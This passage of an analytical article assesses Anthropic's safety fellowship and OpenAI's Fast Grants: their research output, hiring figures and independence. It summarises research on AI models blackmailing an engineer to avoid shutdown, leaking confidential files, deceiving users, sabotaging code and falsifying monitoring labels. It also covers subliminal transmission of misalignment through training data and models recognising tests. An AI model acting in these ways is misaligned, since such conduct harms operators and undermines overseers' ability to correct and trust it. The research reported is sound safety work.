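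Anthropic also changed what it counts. The earlier figure was for fellows who "produced papers", which could include a manuscript that no one outside had seen. The later figure is stricter because it requires the work to be published, but looser because it includes work other than papers, such as a software tool and a benchmark. Growth may also have lowered the rate, if mentors now have less time for each fellow or if the newer engineering tracks lead to fewer papers. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by publishing a rate for each cohort.

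Both figures count people, so fellows who share a paper are each counted separately. The figures also don't measure quality, since a small benchmark presumably counts as much as a paper in *Nature*.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Two fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, led the project that was published in *Nature* in 2026. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI. The team found that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to it, and called this subliminal learning.

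Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the answers that remain. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
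4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student sometimes chooses cats much more often than before the training. The filter was fairly strict, removing 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Science in Poland reported that the effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code.

The researchers found that misalignment could spread in the same way as a harmless trait like a love of cats. Anthropic says that training on a misaligned model's written reasoning can make the student model misaligned, even when the reasoning looks fine. Developers often train models on text from other models, and they could miss the problem if they check that text only for harmful content.

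According to Anthropic, the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, meaning the model each started from. But according to DAIR.AI's summary *Subliminal Learning*, the later *Nature* version includes a small experiment on handwritten digits in which the effect crossed between models with different starting points. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also cites later work in which researchers passed traits between different kinds of models by using ordinary language instead of numbers. A shared base model probably makes the effect much more likely without being necessary.

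### How robust is subliminal learning?

Nief and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, argue that the effect comes from a common shortcut in training called LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA keeps the original weights, W₀, and learns a small correction to them:

new weights = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

B and A are narrow tables of numbers. The rank, r, sets how narrow they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training would adjust 16 million numbers. At rank 8, which the original team used for its open models, LoRA learns 2 × 8 × 4,000, or 64,000 numbers.

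The Chicago researchers tried many ranks on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows how often it did so after training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. One row is for tests with the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as in training, and the other is for tests without one.

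| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system prompt | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| No system prompt | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest in the middle of the range and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It nearly disappeared when the researchers removed a system prompt that only identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. They recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen".

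These limits are serious, but "artifact" may be too dismissive a word. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, so a problem that occurs only with LoRA could still affect many models. The Chicago team also found the effect for more animals than the original researchers had in open models, because the effect required a higher rank for some animals. The team could not test the explanation on the OpenAI models that Cloud and Le's team had used, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

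Other results are mixed. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers and found strong transmission for two of five animals, weak transmission for two and no significant effect for the fifth. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle, citing two other papers.

The original team acknowledged that the mechanism was unclear and that favorite animals and trees were simplistic traits, according to Nature Asia. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) offers one clue about the mechanism. It followed small open models through their initial training and found that as they became better at passing on a preference for dogs, the first numbers in the teachers' lists became less varied. The preference may therefore affect which numbers a teacher produces more often, but too slightly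 for a person reading the lists to notice.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In the project on agentic misalignment, fellows tested how 16 leading AI models from several developers behave when they work on their own in simulated companies. The models could send emails and read sensitive information. In some scenarios the company planned to replace the model, while in others the company's goals conflicted with the goals the researchers had given the model. Models from different developers sometimes deliberately caused harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

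The experiment is good evidence that the models could behave this way, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in a real office. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone who wants a vivid example will naturally look for situations in which a model behaves badly.

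Lynch and colleagues released the scenarios from their experiment, and *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) rebuilt two of them, one in which a model could blackmail an executive and one in which it could send confidential files to a competitor. Newer models clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit a length limit before the model had decided what to do, but the model rejected blackmail every time in its reasoning up to that point.

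This result is less reassuring because the scenarios had been public for about a year. Developers may have trained their models to handle them, and later models' training data may have included descriptions of them. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test needs harder, less well-known scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic published four new case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, or coached whistleblowers. A model's refusal to blackmail in the earlier test is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

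### From Dallas to Austin

Two fellows, Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski, built a tool that shows some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic mentored them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the tool's release on 29 May 2025, about ten weeks after the first fellows were due to start.

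Reading a model's internal activity directly is difficult because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated concepts. The tool therefore relies on transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate parts of the model in a more readable form. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the calculation:

z = f(W_enc × h + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec × z + b_dec

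Here h is the list of numbers that enters one part of the model, and z is a much longer list of features. The function f prevents any feature from being negative, and training leaves most of them at zero. The transcoder learns the numbers in W and b so that its predicted output matches the real one. Because only a few features are active at once, each can ideally stand for one recognizable concept, such as Texas.

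The tool calculates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the model's next word, then removes the weak connections. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the main influences on that word.

The fellows tried this on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph included a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital.

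A graph alone could be misleading, so they changed the features to see what would happen. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times the values from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model's most likely next words changed accordingly:

| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |

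This is convincing evidence that the Texas features helped determine the answer. In another test, the fellows suppressed Spanish features as the model completed a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and the model switched to English.

The examples are also very simple, and Anthropic's researchers had already reported both patterns in other models. The tool explains one prompt at a time, and people still have to label most of the features by hand. It often misses the features that determine which earlier words a model attends to. Transcoders also make errors, and a graph can miss an important step if much of the influence passes through those errors. Hanna and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with at most 2 billion in earlier open-source work.

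### Using models to audit other models

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool that automates much of an alignment audit. Fellows developed it with participants in MATS, the nonprofit training program. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and one AI model, the auditor, acts it out with the model being tested. The auditor can invent files, play a customer, or rewind the conversation and try something else. Another model then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, so researchers know which conversations to read first.

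In one scenario, the target works as a financial adviser. It finds a file showing that new instructions the next day will tell it to push every client into high-risk investments. The researcher wants to know whether the target will try to prevent the change.

The team tested 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Five models each audited every target using all the descriptions, producing 555 transcripts per target. The same five models then judged every transcript, giving each target 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates the team found concerning.

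The ranking deserves some caution because judges may favor models from their own developer. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Two of the five judges were Claude models, two were OpenAI's and one was Google's, while none came from the developers of Grok-4 or Kimi K2. Averaging the judges' scores reduces this bias but does not remove it. The team described the test as a pilot, not a definitive benchmark.

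The targets may also have detected that they were being tested. Some messages carried dates from 2024, before many models' training data ends. The auditors also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats. The team thought test awareness had probably made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look slightly better on behaviors such as self-preservation.

Some target models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the files explicitly described this as harmless. The team took this as support for the idea that models partly play a role, and do what would make sense in a story. This idea may also apply to the blackmail experiment, because an employee who discovers a secret plan to replace them is a familiar character in fiction. A real company could still suffer if a model acted out such a story with its email account, but the behavior might be much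 less common in ordinary work.

Later versions were meant to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to keep models from recognizing a test. According to Anthropic, version 3 has an add-on that runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that a model would have in real use.

### Explaining the rules before the examples

Developers write long documents, called model specs or constitutions, about how their models should behave, and then usually fine-tune the models on examples of good behavior. The Decoder reports that a team led by Chloe Li considered this approach superficial, because examples show a model what to do without explaining why. The problem should matter most in situations the examples don't cover.

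In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues proposed adding a step between a model's general training and its alignment training. In this step, they train the model on artificial documents about its spec, including internal memos, research reports and blog posts that discuss the rules and the reasons for them. Their colleagues were Sara Price, Samuel Marks and Jonathan Kutasov. Anthropic had listed Price and Marks as possible mentors for fellows.

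The researchers illustrated the idea with cheese, in an example that Anthropic posted on social media and PulseAugur collected. They trained a model to say only that it liked certain cheeses. If the model had already been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, it developed broad pro-American values. If the documents attributed them to affordability, it came to value affordability.

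The more practical test used two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic proposes Model Spec Midtraining to improve alignment generalization* (2026) reports that midtraining followed by fine-tuning sharply reduced agentic misalignment in simulated scenarios. This is promising, but good behavior there may not carry over to real work, and no independent replication seems to exist yet.

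In the cheese experiment, someone who checked only the fine-tuning examples would see harmless opinions about cheese and could miss the political values the model was picking up. As with subliminal learning, a developer has to know where a model came from as well as what its latest training data contains.

### What did Anthropic add?

Fellows could run most of these experiments with public tools. The table lists what they used and what Anthropic contributed beyond the usual stipend, compute funding and mentoring.

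| Project | Main models and tools | Anthropic's further contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal learning | OpenAI models through its API; open Qwen models | None known |
| Agentic misalignment | 16 models from several developers | Staff saw the same problem in Claude 4 during its training |
| Circuit tracing | Open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba | The method, which the mentors had helped invent |
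| Petri | Public APIs; testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute | Earlier auditing agents that staff had used on Claude |
| Model spec midtraining | Open Qwen models | None known |

The mentors' knowledge of the method mattered a great deal for circuit tracing. Other researchers could read how it worked, but no one had released code for it when Hanna and Piotrowski began. The team also trained many of the transcoders itself, which takes a lot of computing power. A student with the same idea and a small budget would have struggled to build the tool in ten weeks.

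Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic found several problems when it assessed Claude 4 during training, including agentic misalignment. It is unclear whether the fellows saw those results, but a mentor who had seen them would have had good reason to think the behavior was worth testing in other companies' models. An outsider with the same API access might have spent weeks on scenarios in which the models did not misbehave.

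### Who uses the results?

Petri seems to have the most practical use. According to Anthropic, it has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also says that the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The second claim is especially credible because the institute could easily contradict it. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

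The circuit tools reached people outside Anthropic through Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make an attribution graph without writing code. Decode Research, which runs the site, built that part of the project. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, users have generated almost 5,000 graphs. This shows interest in the tools, but one visitor could have made dozens of graphs, and the figure doesn't measure how many led to a discovery.

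Subliminal learning has clearly influenced research, and the evidence for this does not rely on Anthropic's own claims. At least five papers in 2026 tested, explained or extended it. Outside researchers have also treated it as a warning. Hollinsworth, a researcher at FAR.AI, told Hughes that it was another reminder of how little developers understand about training powerful models safely.

Fellows have also studied how AI can be used in cyberattacks and worked on defenses against jailbreaks. Anthropic says that one fellow's method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks became "a key component" of its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for its more capable models. That would be the program's most direct effect on a deployed product, but the fellowship may not have produced the method. The paper on it in Anthropic's list of publications dates from November 2024, a month before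 the program was announced and four months before the first cohort. The researcher may have developed the method as an outside collaborator, in the sort of informal arrangement that inspired the program, and become a fellow later.

### What can a fellow do in a few months?

Anthropic chose these projects to advertise the program, so they are probably among its best. They are also limited evidence of what fellows can do in the current four-month term, because four of the five appeared in 2025 and almost certainly came from the pilot, when fellows had six months. *Model Spec Midtraining* appeared on 5 May 2026, too early to have come from the cohort that was due to start that month.

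Still, some of the work fit into four months. The circuit tools took about ten weeks, and the first version of the subliminal learning paper appeared in July 2025, about four months after the pilot began. In both cases, the fellows could quickly find out whether an idea was working. Training a student on lists of numbers and asking about its favorite animal probably takes hours, so a failed attempt wastes little time. Petri can make experiments even faster. The team used it to rebuild one in about 15 minutes that had originally taken more than an afternoon.

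Working on questions their mentors already knew well also helped the fellows. Hanna and Piotrowski made their mentors' existing method usable by other people. Three months before Petri, Anthropic's alignment team had published a report on AI agents that audit models. Kutasov, Price and Marks all co-wrote both *Model Spec Midtraining* and *Teaching Claude Why*, which appeared within days of each other and dealt with similar questions. Subliminal learning was a less familiar topic, but Nief and colleagues describe even that work as a follow-up to earlier research on how narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned.

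A researcher who wants to develop a new mathematical theory of alignment, or to study how people's use of AI changes over several years, would need a different kind of support.

Explaining a result can also take much longer than finding it. Cloud and Le's team found the main effect within about four months, but the Chicago researchers' account of when it occurs did not appear until June 2026, and in papers that October, researchers were still trying to work out how it happens.

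## Do these programs bring in newcomers, and how many then join the sponsor?

OpenAI invited people with no experience in alignment to apply for the Fast Grants, and Anthropic similarly invites newcomers to apply for its fellowship. Neither company appears to have published how many of the people it chose were new to the field. For a few of them, CVs and publication lists can show whether they had worked on alignment before.

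A workable definition of a newcomer is someone who, before the award, had not published a paper on alignment, held a job in it, or gone through a program that trains people for it. This can be checked from a CV. The definition is generous in that it includes people who have read about alignment for years without publishing anything. Interpretability researchers are harder to classify, since linguists and others have long studied the inside of language models for reasons unrelated to safety.

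### Were the grant recipients new to alignment?

Michael Hanna, who helped build the circuit-tracing tool as an Anthropic fellow, was earlier an OpenAI Superalignment Fellow. He announced that award in April 2024 and planned to study how capabilities differ between larger and smaller models. His award brings the number of confirmed Fast Grants to five.

Hanna was not a newcomer by then. In January 2023, he had joined REMIX, a program in which the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research taught people interpretability. There he studied how GPT-2 determines that one number is greater than another, and the project became a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to his CV, he also presented the work to DeepMind's interpretability team in November 2023, a month before OpenAI announced the grants.

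Hanna was much closer to being a newcomer in December 2022. He was in the first year of a doctorate in computational linguistics, and one of his earlier papers examined whether a language model could identify the broader category a word belongs to, such as "bird" for "robin". If anyone recruited him into alignment, it was probably Redwood, 15 months before OpenAI's award.

Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda do not count as newcomers either, because both had published on the weaknesses of safety training in 2023. Panda (2026) lists two talks he gave that autumn on the alignment of language models, at the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich, and gives the grant amount as $200,000. Most of his earlier papers were about privacy and security, so he had moved toward alignment fairly recently, but before the Fast Grants existed.

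The other three awards are harder to classify. Constantin Venhoff's group at Oxford already worked on AI safety, but it is unclear whether he had done so himself before the award. The earlier records of Yu Meng and of the researcher known only as RS are also unclear.

Two of the five confirmed awards therefore went to people already in the field, and up to three may have gone to newcomers. Nobody has publicly identified the other 45 winners as a group, so newcomers could have received anywhere from 0 to 48 awards.

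The known cases probably understate the share of grants that went to newcomers, because winners who already knew the subject, like Qi and Panda, were more likely to publish something that mentioned the grant.

### Had the fellows already trained elsewhere?

Hanna was not a newcomer when he became an Anthropic fellow, either. By the time he arrived in Berkeley in March 2025, he had been through Redwood's program and had held OpenAI's fellowship for most of a year. It is unclear whether Mateusz Piotrowski, his partner on the circuit-tracing tool, or Alex Cloud and Minh Le, who led the subliminal learning project, had similar training. One person is far too few to estimate how many fellows were newcomers.

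It is also unclear how many had been through MATS, the nonprofit training program. Its participants worked with Anthropic's fellows on the auditing tool Petri. MATS would be a natural first step for someone who wanted to apply to Anthropic later, but that doesn't show that many people take it.

Anthropic says that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, cybersecurity and other quantitative fields. This is some evidence that the program reaches beyond machine learning, although a physicist may have spent a year or two on alignment before applying.

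Hanna's record also shows why adding up participants across programs would exaggerate the number of people they brought in. He received a Google PhD Fellowship in October 2025, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supported him within 18 months. The total would count him three times, although he had entered the field before any of them paid him.

### Who can accept the invitation?

Anthropic has removed most requirements for knowledge of alignment, and a newcomer can meet the remaining requirements without having read an alignment paper. But applicants still need Python, full-time availability and an existing work permit, which excludes many people. The typical successful newcomer is therefore likely to be a fast programmer who can afford to leave a job or pause a degree. A mathematician who works with pen and paper may have useful ideas but would struggle with the timed coding tests. Hanna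 went to Berkeley from a doctoral program in Amsterdam, but under the current rules, another student there without a work permit could not take a place.

The Fast Grants excluded different people. A student could stay in Amsterdam and did not have to pass a coding test. OpenAI thought smart graduate students could often make large contributions and wanted to "empower them directly". But an engineer outside a university was ineligible for the student fellowship and would have needed an ordinary grant, whose short application form left reviewers to rely heavily on past work.

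So an unknown engineer in London probably had a better chance with Anthropic, while a doctoral student in Amsterdam with several papers probably had a better chance with OpenAI. Neither program was a realistic start for someone in Nairobi who had never done research. That may be reasonable, since a four-month fellowship leaves little time to teach the basics, but such a fellowship suits a much narrower group than "no experience needed" suggests.

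Anthropic has also broadened the field it hopes fellows will enter. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, it wanted safety fellows who were excited to move into "full-time empirical AI safety research". When it expanded the program to five tracks, it asked applicants to every track to be excited about "empirical AI research". A newcomer by any definition could therefore do well in the reinforcement learning track without ever working on alignment.

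### Anthropic's hiring figures

Anthropic has described the hiring share, meaning the share of fellows who go on to work for the sponsor, in three ways.

| Where Anthropic published it | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Job notice for the cohorts of May and July 2026 | Over 40% | Fellows in previous cohorts who received a full-time offer |
| Job notice for cohorts from July 2026 onward | 25% to 50% | Fellows in previous cohorts who received a full-time offer |
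| Announcement for the January 2027 cohort | Over 35% | Fellows from past cohorts who joined to work full time on AI safety |

The 40% figure is the share of fellows who received offers, and the 35% figure is the share who joined, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily show a decline. The second share should be lower because some people turn down offers. If both figures described the same group, nearly nine in ten of the fellows with offers would have accepted. The figures probably cover different groups, though, because Anthropic kept adding cohorts.

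The range of 25% to 50% most likely reflects differences between cohorts, and the overall average would depend on their sizes. For example, if a cohort of 12 had a rate of 50% and a cohort of 40 had a rate of 25%, 16 of the 52 fellows would have received offers, or about 31%. Anthropic hasn't published the size of each cohort or the number of offers it received, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate is rising or falling.

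A share of 35% would mean that Anthropic hired about 53 fellows if 150 of the more than 200 belonged to past cohorts, or 70 if all 200 did. Either number is at least twice the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team when the company dissolved it. The program has clearly become an important way for Anthropic to hire safety researchers.

The 35% figure may overstate a newcomer's chance of being hired. If, for example, half of the fellows had worked on alignment before, and Anthropic hired 50% of them and 20% of the newcomers, the overall share would be 35%. An engineer deciding whether to quit a secure job for the fellowship would need to know the rate for newcomers, which Anthropic does not publish. The company also says it does not guarantee anyone an offer.

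### How many people does a fellowship add to the field?

Hiring shares are sometimes taken as evidence that a program is enlarging the field. What matters for that purpose is how many more of the fellows work on alignment than would have done so without the program:

people added = fellows in alignment afterwards − fellows who would have been in alignment anyway

Suppose a program has 100 fellows, of whom 35 later join the sponsor, 30 work on alignment elsewhere, and 35 do something else. The hiring share is 35% however many of them would have worked on alignment without the program. But the program adds 10 people to the field if 55 would have done so, and 50 people if only 15 would have.

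Some hires come from universities, nonprofits or independent research. If Anthropic hires a researcher from a university alignment group, the hiring share rises by as much as if it hires a web developer who had never considered the subject, but only the web developer makes the field larger. The researcher may still become more productive at Anthropic, with more compute and better colleagues.

A program whose sponsor hired none of its fellows could also add many people to the field, if the fellows all went to nonprofits or returned to universities to start new groups. Anthropic says it has "supported many more fellows" to work full time on safety at other organizations. If "many more" means more than it hired, over 70% of past fellows are still working on safety, which would be an excellent result, but if it only means many others, the total could be much lower.

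The calculation leaves out the applicants who did not get the jobs. If Anthropic had a fixed number of openings, a fellow who took one displaced another candidate, who might then have left the field. If Anthropic would otherwise have left the job empty for lack of a good enough candidate, the fellow displaced no one. The shortage of alignment researchers makes the second case more plausible for experienced people than for junior ones, since many more people apply for junior jobs.

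### Where the grant recipients went

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure for the Fast Grants. It could easily calculate one by comparing its lists of winners and employees, though it may know less about winners who went elsewhere.

The careers of three recipients are public enough to follow. Qi joined OpenAI. Hanna became an Anthropic fellow and remained a doctoral student. Panda finished his doctorate at Princeton in 2024 and became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Maryland. He now works on reinforcement learning at Together AI, a company that provides computing for open models.

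One of the three joined OpenAI. That is close to the share of fellows Anthropic hires, but three people are too few for a meaningful comparison. OpenAI also had much less contact with its grantees than Anthropic has with its fellows, so the Fast Grants were probably less useful as a job trial.

A grant can also help someone stay in research by making later grants easier to get. Panda's paper with Qi won an Outstanding Paper Award in April 2025 at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Later that year, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy gave Panda three grants totaling $838,000, more than four times the Fast Grant. One was to study encoded reasoning, in which a model does some of its thinking without showing it in its written steps. The Fast Grant probably made these easier to get, although Panda already had a strong record.

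### Physicists, philosophers and lawyers

In October 2026, Anthropic opened applications for two fellowships that recruit well beyond computer science. STEM Fellows come from mathematics, engineering and the natural sciences, and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* reports that both programs run from 12 January to 8 May 2027 and pay between $100,000 and $167,000 for the four months.

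Neither program is aimed at beginners. STEM Fellows need a doctorate and several years of experience, such as a postdoctoral or faculty position. Conceptual Reasoning Fellows may be finishing a doctorate or have equivalent research experience, but must already use Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in their daily work. Applicants for both complete a take-home exercise and discuss possible projects with researchers and mentors.

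The STEM fellowship follows a pilot with more than 20 fellows in the summer of 2026. Anthropic described its goal as "an AI scientist" that could plan long investigations and judge experiments well. Anthropic suggested that a materials scientist might find that Claude struggles to reason about whether a material's structure is stable, then build a system that produces practice tasks to improve that reasoning.

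The table compares these programs with the AI safety fellowship. The weekly pay for 2027 is the total divided by the program's length of just under 17 weeks.

| | AI safety, 2026 terms | STEM pilot, 2026 | STEM, 2027 | Conceptual Reasoning, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Weekly pay | $3,850 | About $3,800 | About $6,000 to $10,000 | About $6,000 to $10,000 |
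| Doctorate | Not needed | Finished or in progress, or equivalent experience | Required | Finished or in progress, or equivalent experience |
| Main work | Research on safety questions | Testing and improving Claude | Tests, datasets and simulations for Claude | Tests and training environments for Claude |
| Expected result | Public output, such as a paper | Results Anthropic can use within three months | Tests and data for Claude | Tests and training environments |

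An economist on the new fellowship could earn up to two and a half times as much as a safety fellow over the same four months. Part of the gap reflects seniority, because professors are paid more than recent graduates, but the new programs still don't seem like a cheap way to widen access to alignment.

Most of the STEM work looks like product development. According to Business Today, Anthropic says the pilot's datasets and tests now inform Claude's training and internal science evaluations. A chemist who helps Claude plan better experiments makes it more useful to other chemists. The work does little to ensure that Claude does what its operators intend, and it could make any failure to do so more harmful.

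These projects overlap somewhat with alignment. Anthropic asked pilot fellows to write tests that are hard to game and to find where models are "confidently wrong". A model that learns to flag when the data do not support its conclusion is easier to trust in any subject. But Anthropic wanted these projects to improve Claude's scientific work, so alignment benefits would mostly be a side effect.

The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship has a stronger claim to count as alignment work. Its fellows work on problems with no single checkable answer, such as a philosophical case about what someone ought to believe, or the costs and benefits of a regulation. Training a model on such problems runs into the same difficulty that led OpenAI to set up the Superalignment team, because people may reward the answer that merely sounds best. A philosopher who finds a reliable way to judge such answers would contribute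 to scalable oversight.

Better conceptual reasoning could also help AI systems do alignment research themselves, because a model that can write code but can't judge which experiments are worth running would do this research poorly.

Whether this recruits philosophers into alignment depends on the projects. A lawyer who builds a dataset of regulatory cases and returns to a law school in May has improved Claude's legal reasoning but may never think about alignment again. Nearly all of these fellows could pass the newcomer test, so counting them as new alignment researchers would make Anthropic's record look much better than it is. A fair count would also depend on what they worked on during the fellowship and a year later.

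Anthropic gave the STEM pilot fellows access to its internal tools for evaluating models, while safety fellows mainly use publicly available tools. This makes sense because a scientist who is improving Claude has to know how Anthropic measures improvement. But a materials scientist with no interest in alignment could then see more of Anthropic's testing than someone who came to study whether its models are safe.

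### When researchers move to the developers

The case for moving to a developer is strongest for research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute. OpenAI is largely right that developers are best placed to do this work, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. An employee may be able to examine the internals of a model that outsiders can only prompt.

Researchers at a developer can also train others. Qi received a grant as a doctoral student and can now supervise newcomers. A mentor who took one new fellow every four months would train 12 in four years, more than many professors could take through a doctorate in that time. But each fellow would get only a few months, and most would need to know how to do research already.

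Newcomers first have to be taught, and universities do much of the teaching. Few company jobs leave as much time for it. Between March 2024 and March 2025, Hanna gave guest lectures on interpretability at five universities in four countries. He also designed a week-long workshop for master's students in Amsterdam. Panda lists 21 students he advised at Maryland. Many worked on subjects such as efficient training or video, but two led papers with him on controlling when models refuse requests and on checking text against a user's safety rules.

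Nonprofits face a similar problem. Redwood's training introduced Hanna to interpretability as a safety researcher would use it, and three large companies later supported Hanna. This was good for Hanna and probably for the field. But if companies hired most of the people who run programs like REMIX, those companies would have fewer trained applicants a few years later.

The fellowships' share of this loss is hard to estimate. Panda left Maryland for a company that had paid for neither his grant nor a fellowship, and AI companies would recruit good researchers even without fellowships. A fellowship probably speeds up some moves by introducing people to future colleagues and getting them used to the pay, which for a safety fellow is equivalent to about $200,000 a year.

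Developers also pay some researchers to stay at their current institutions. The AI Security Institute names Anthropic among the original backers of its pooled fund, The Alignment Project. A grant from such a fund cannot match a company salary, but it can pay for a university group's students and computing.

Whether a researcher should join the sponsor depends on the work they would do next. Someone who needs to study an unreleased model has a good reason to join the company that built it. An adviser with several students has less reason to leave them if the planned experiments use models anyone can download. Anthropic's fellows have done most of their best-known work with public tools.

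Hanna spent six months in Berkeley and released the circuit-tracing tool without leaving his doctoral program. In January 2026, ICLR accepted another paper he wrote with Emmanuel Ameisen, one of his mentors at Anthropic, about how language models plan ahead. He expects to finish his doctorate around March 2027.

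## Can research paid for by a developer stay independent of it?

An Anthropic fellow who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to please the people supervising the research. This doesn't make the research wrong, and developers have paid for work that makes their own models look bad. But a sponsor can influence research without asking anyone to change a result, by choosing the questions, limiting access to its models, controlling what researchers publish, or offering the prospect of a job.

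### Who chooses the question

Fast Grant winners proposed their own projects. Universities generally received the money as a gift, and grantees had to send OpenAI only a short email every quarter and a write-up at the end. If someone at OpenAI disliked where a project was going, they could do little about it, except perhaps withhold the next payment on a grant paid year by year.

The University of Chicago tells its students that an Anthropic fellow's project is "aligned with" the company's research priorities. A mentor pitches the idea and supervises the work closely, so Anthropic can redirect it at almost any point. Even without a rule against it, fellows are unlikely to spend four months asking whether Anthropic's whole approach to safety is mistaken unless a mentor suggests the question.

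OpenAI chose who received the Fast Grants, which gave it another kind of influence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. These researchers may all be honest, but they publish more and win more promotions than their unfunded colleagues, so the field gradually shifts toward their views and methods. The paper gives the example of heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe and effective, and many of these scientists became leaders in their discipline.

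OpenAI could easily have made this kind of selection, since it rejected 98% of its applicants. If 100 of the 2,700 applicants had proposed to show that weak-to-strong generalization could never align a superhuman model, OpenAI could have rejected them all and still funded 50 excellent projects. There is no evidence that it did this, but nobody outside the company can check without seeing the rejected proposals.

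### Access to the models

OpenAI does not give its Safety Fellows internal access, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use public tools. This restricts what they can study, but it also gives the sponsor less power over them, because a researcher who has downloaded an open model doesn't need the sponsor's permission to run another experiment.

Social media research shows what can happen when a company controls the data. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Researchers in a Meta program called Social Science One waited almost two years for data. After they had produced several papers, the data turned out to lack nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Meta omitted these users on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

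In a later project on the 2020 US election, every experimental design needed Meta's approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Alignment researchers could face the same trade-off if developers gave them more internal access. They could study more important systems, but the sponsor would have more say over which experiments they ran, and other researchers would find the results harder to check.

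### Control over publication

OpenAI expected Fast Grant winners to make their results public. Under Anthropic's terms, fellows have the "goal of producing a public output", but this does not give them a right to publish if a mentor objects. The public terms do not appear to specify whether Anthropic reviews papers before release or can delay them. Mentors often co-write the papers, so a fellow would normally need their agreement anyway.

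Some review is sensible because a paper might contain a working jailbreak that the developer needs a few weeks to fix. But the developer could use the same power to delay an embarrassing paper, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

### Hope of a job

More than 35% of past fellows now work at Anthropic, so a fellow can reasonably treat the four months as a long interview. A fellow choosing between two experiments may pick the one they expect the mentor to like, even if the mentor would have welcomed the other. Fast Grant winners dealt with OpenAI's staff much less, so they had less reason to try to impress them.

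Ending the fellowships would not remove this pressure. Developers are among the field's main employers, so a doctoral student who has never taken their money may still prefer not to annoy them.

### The case against industry money

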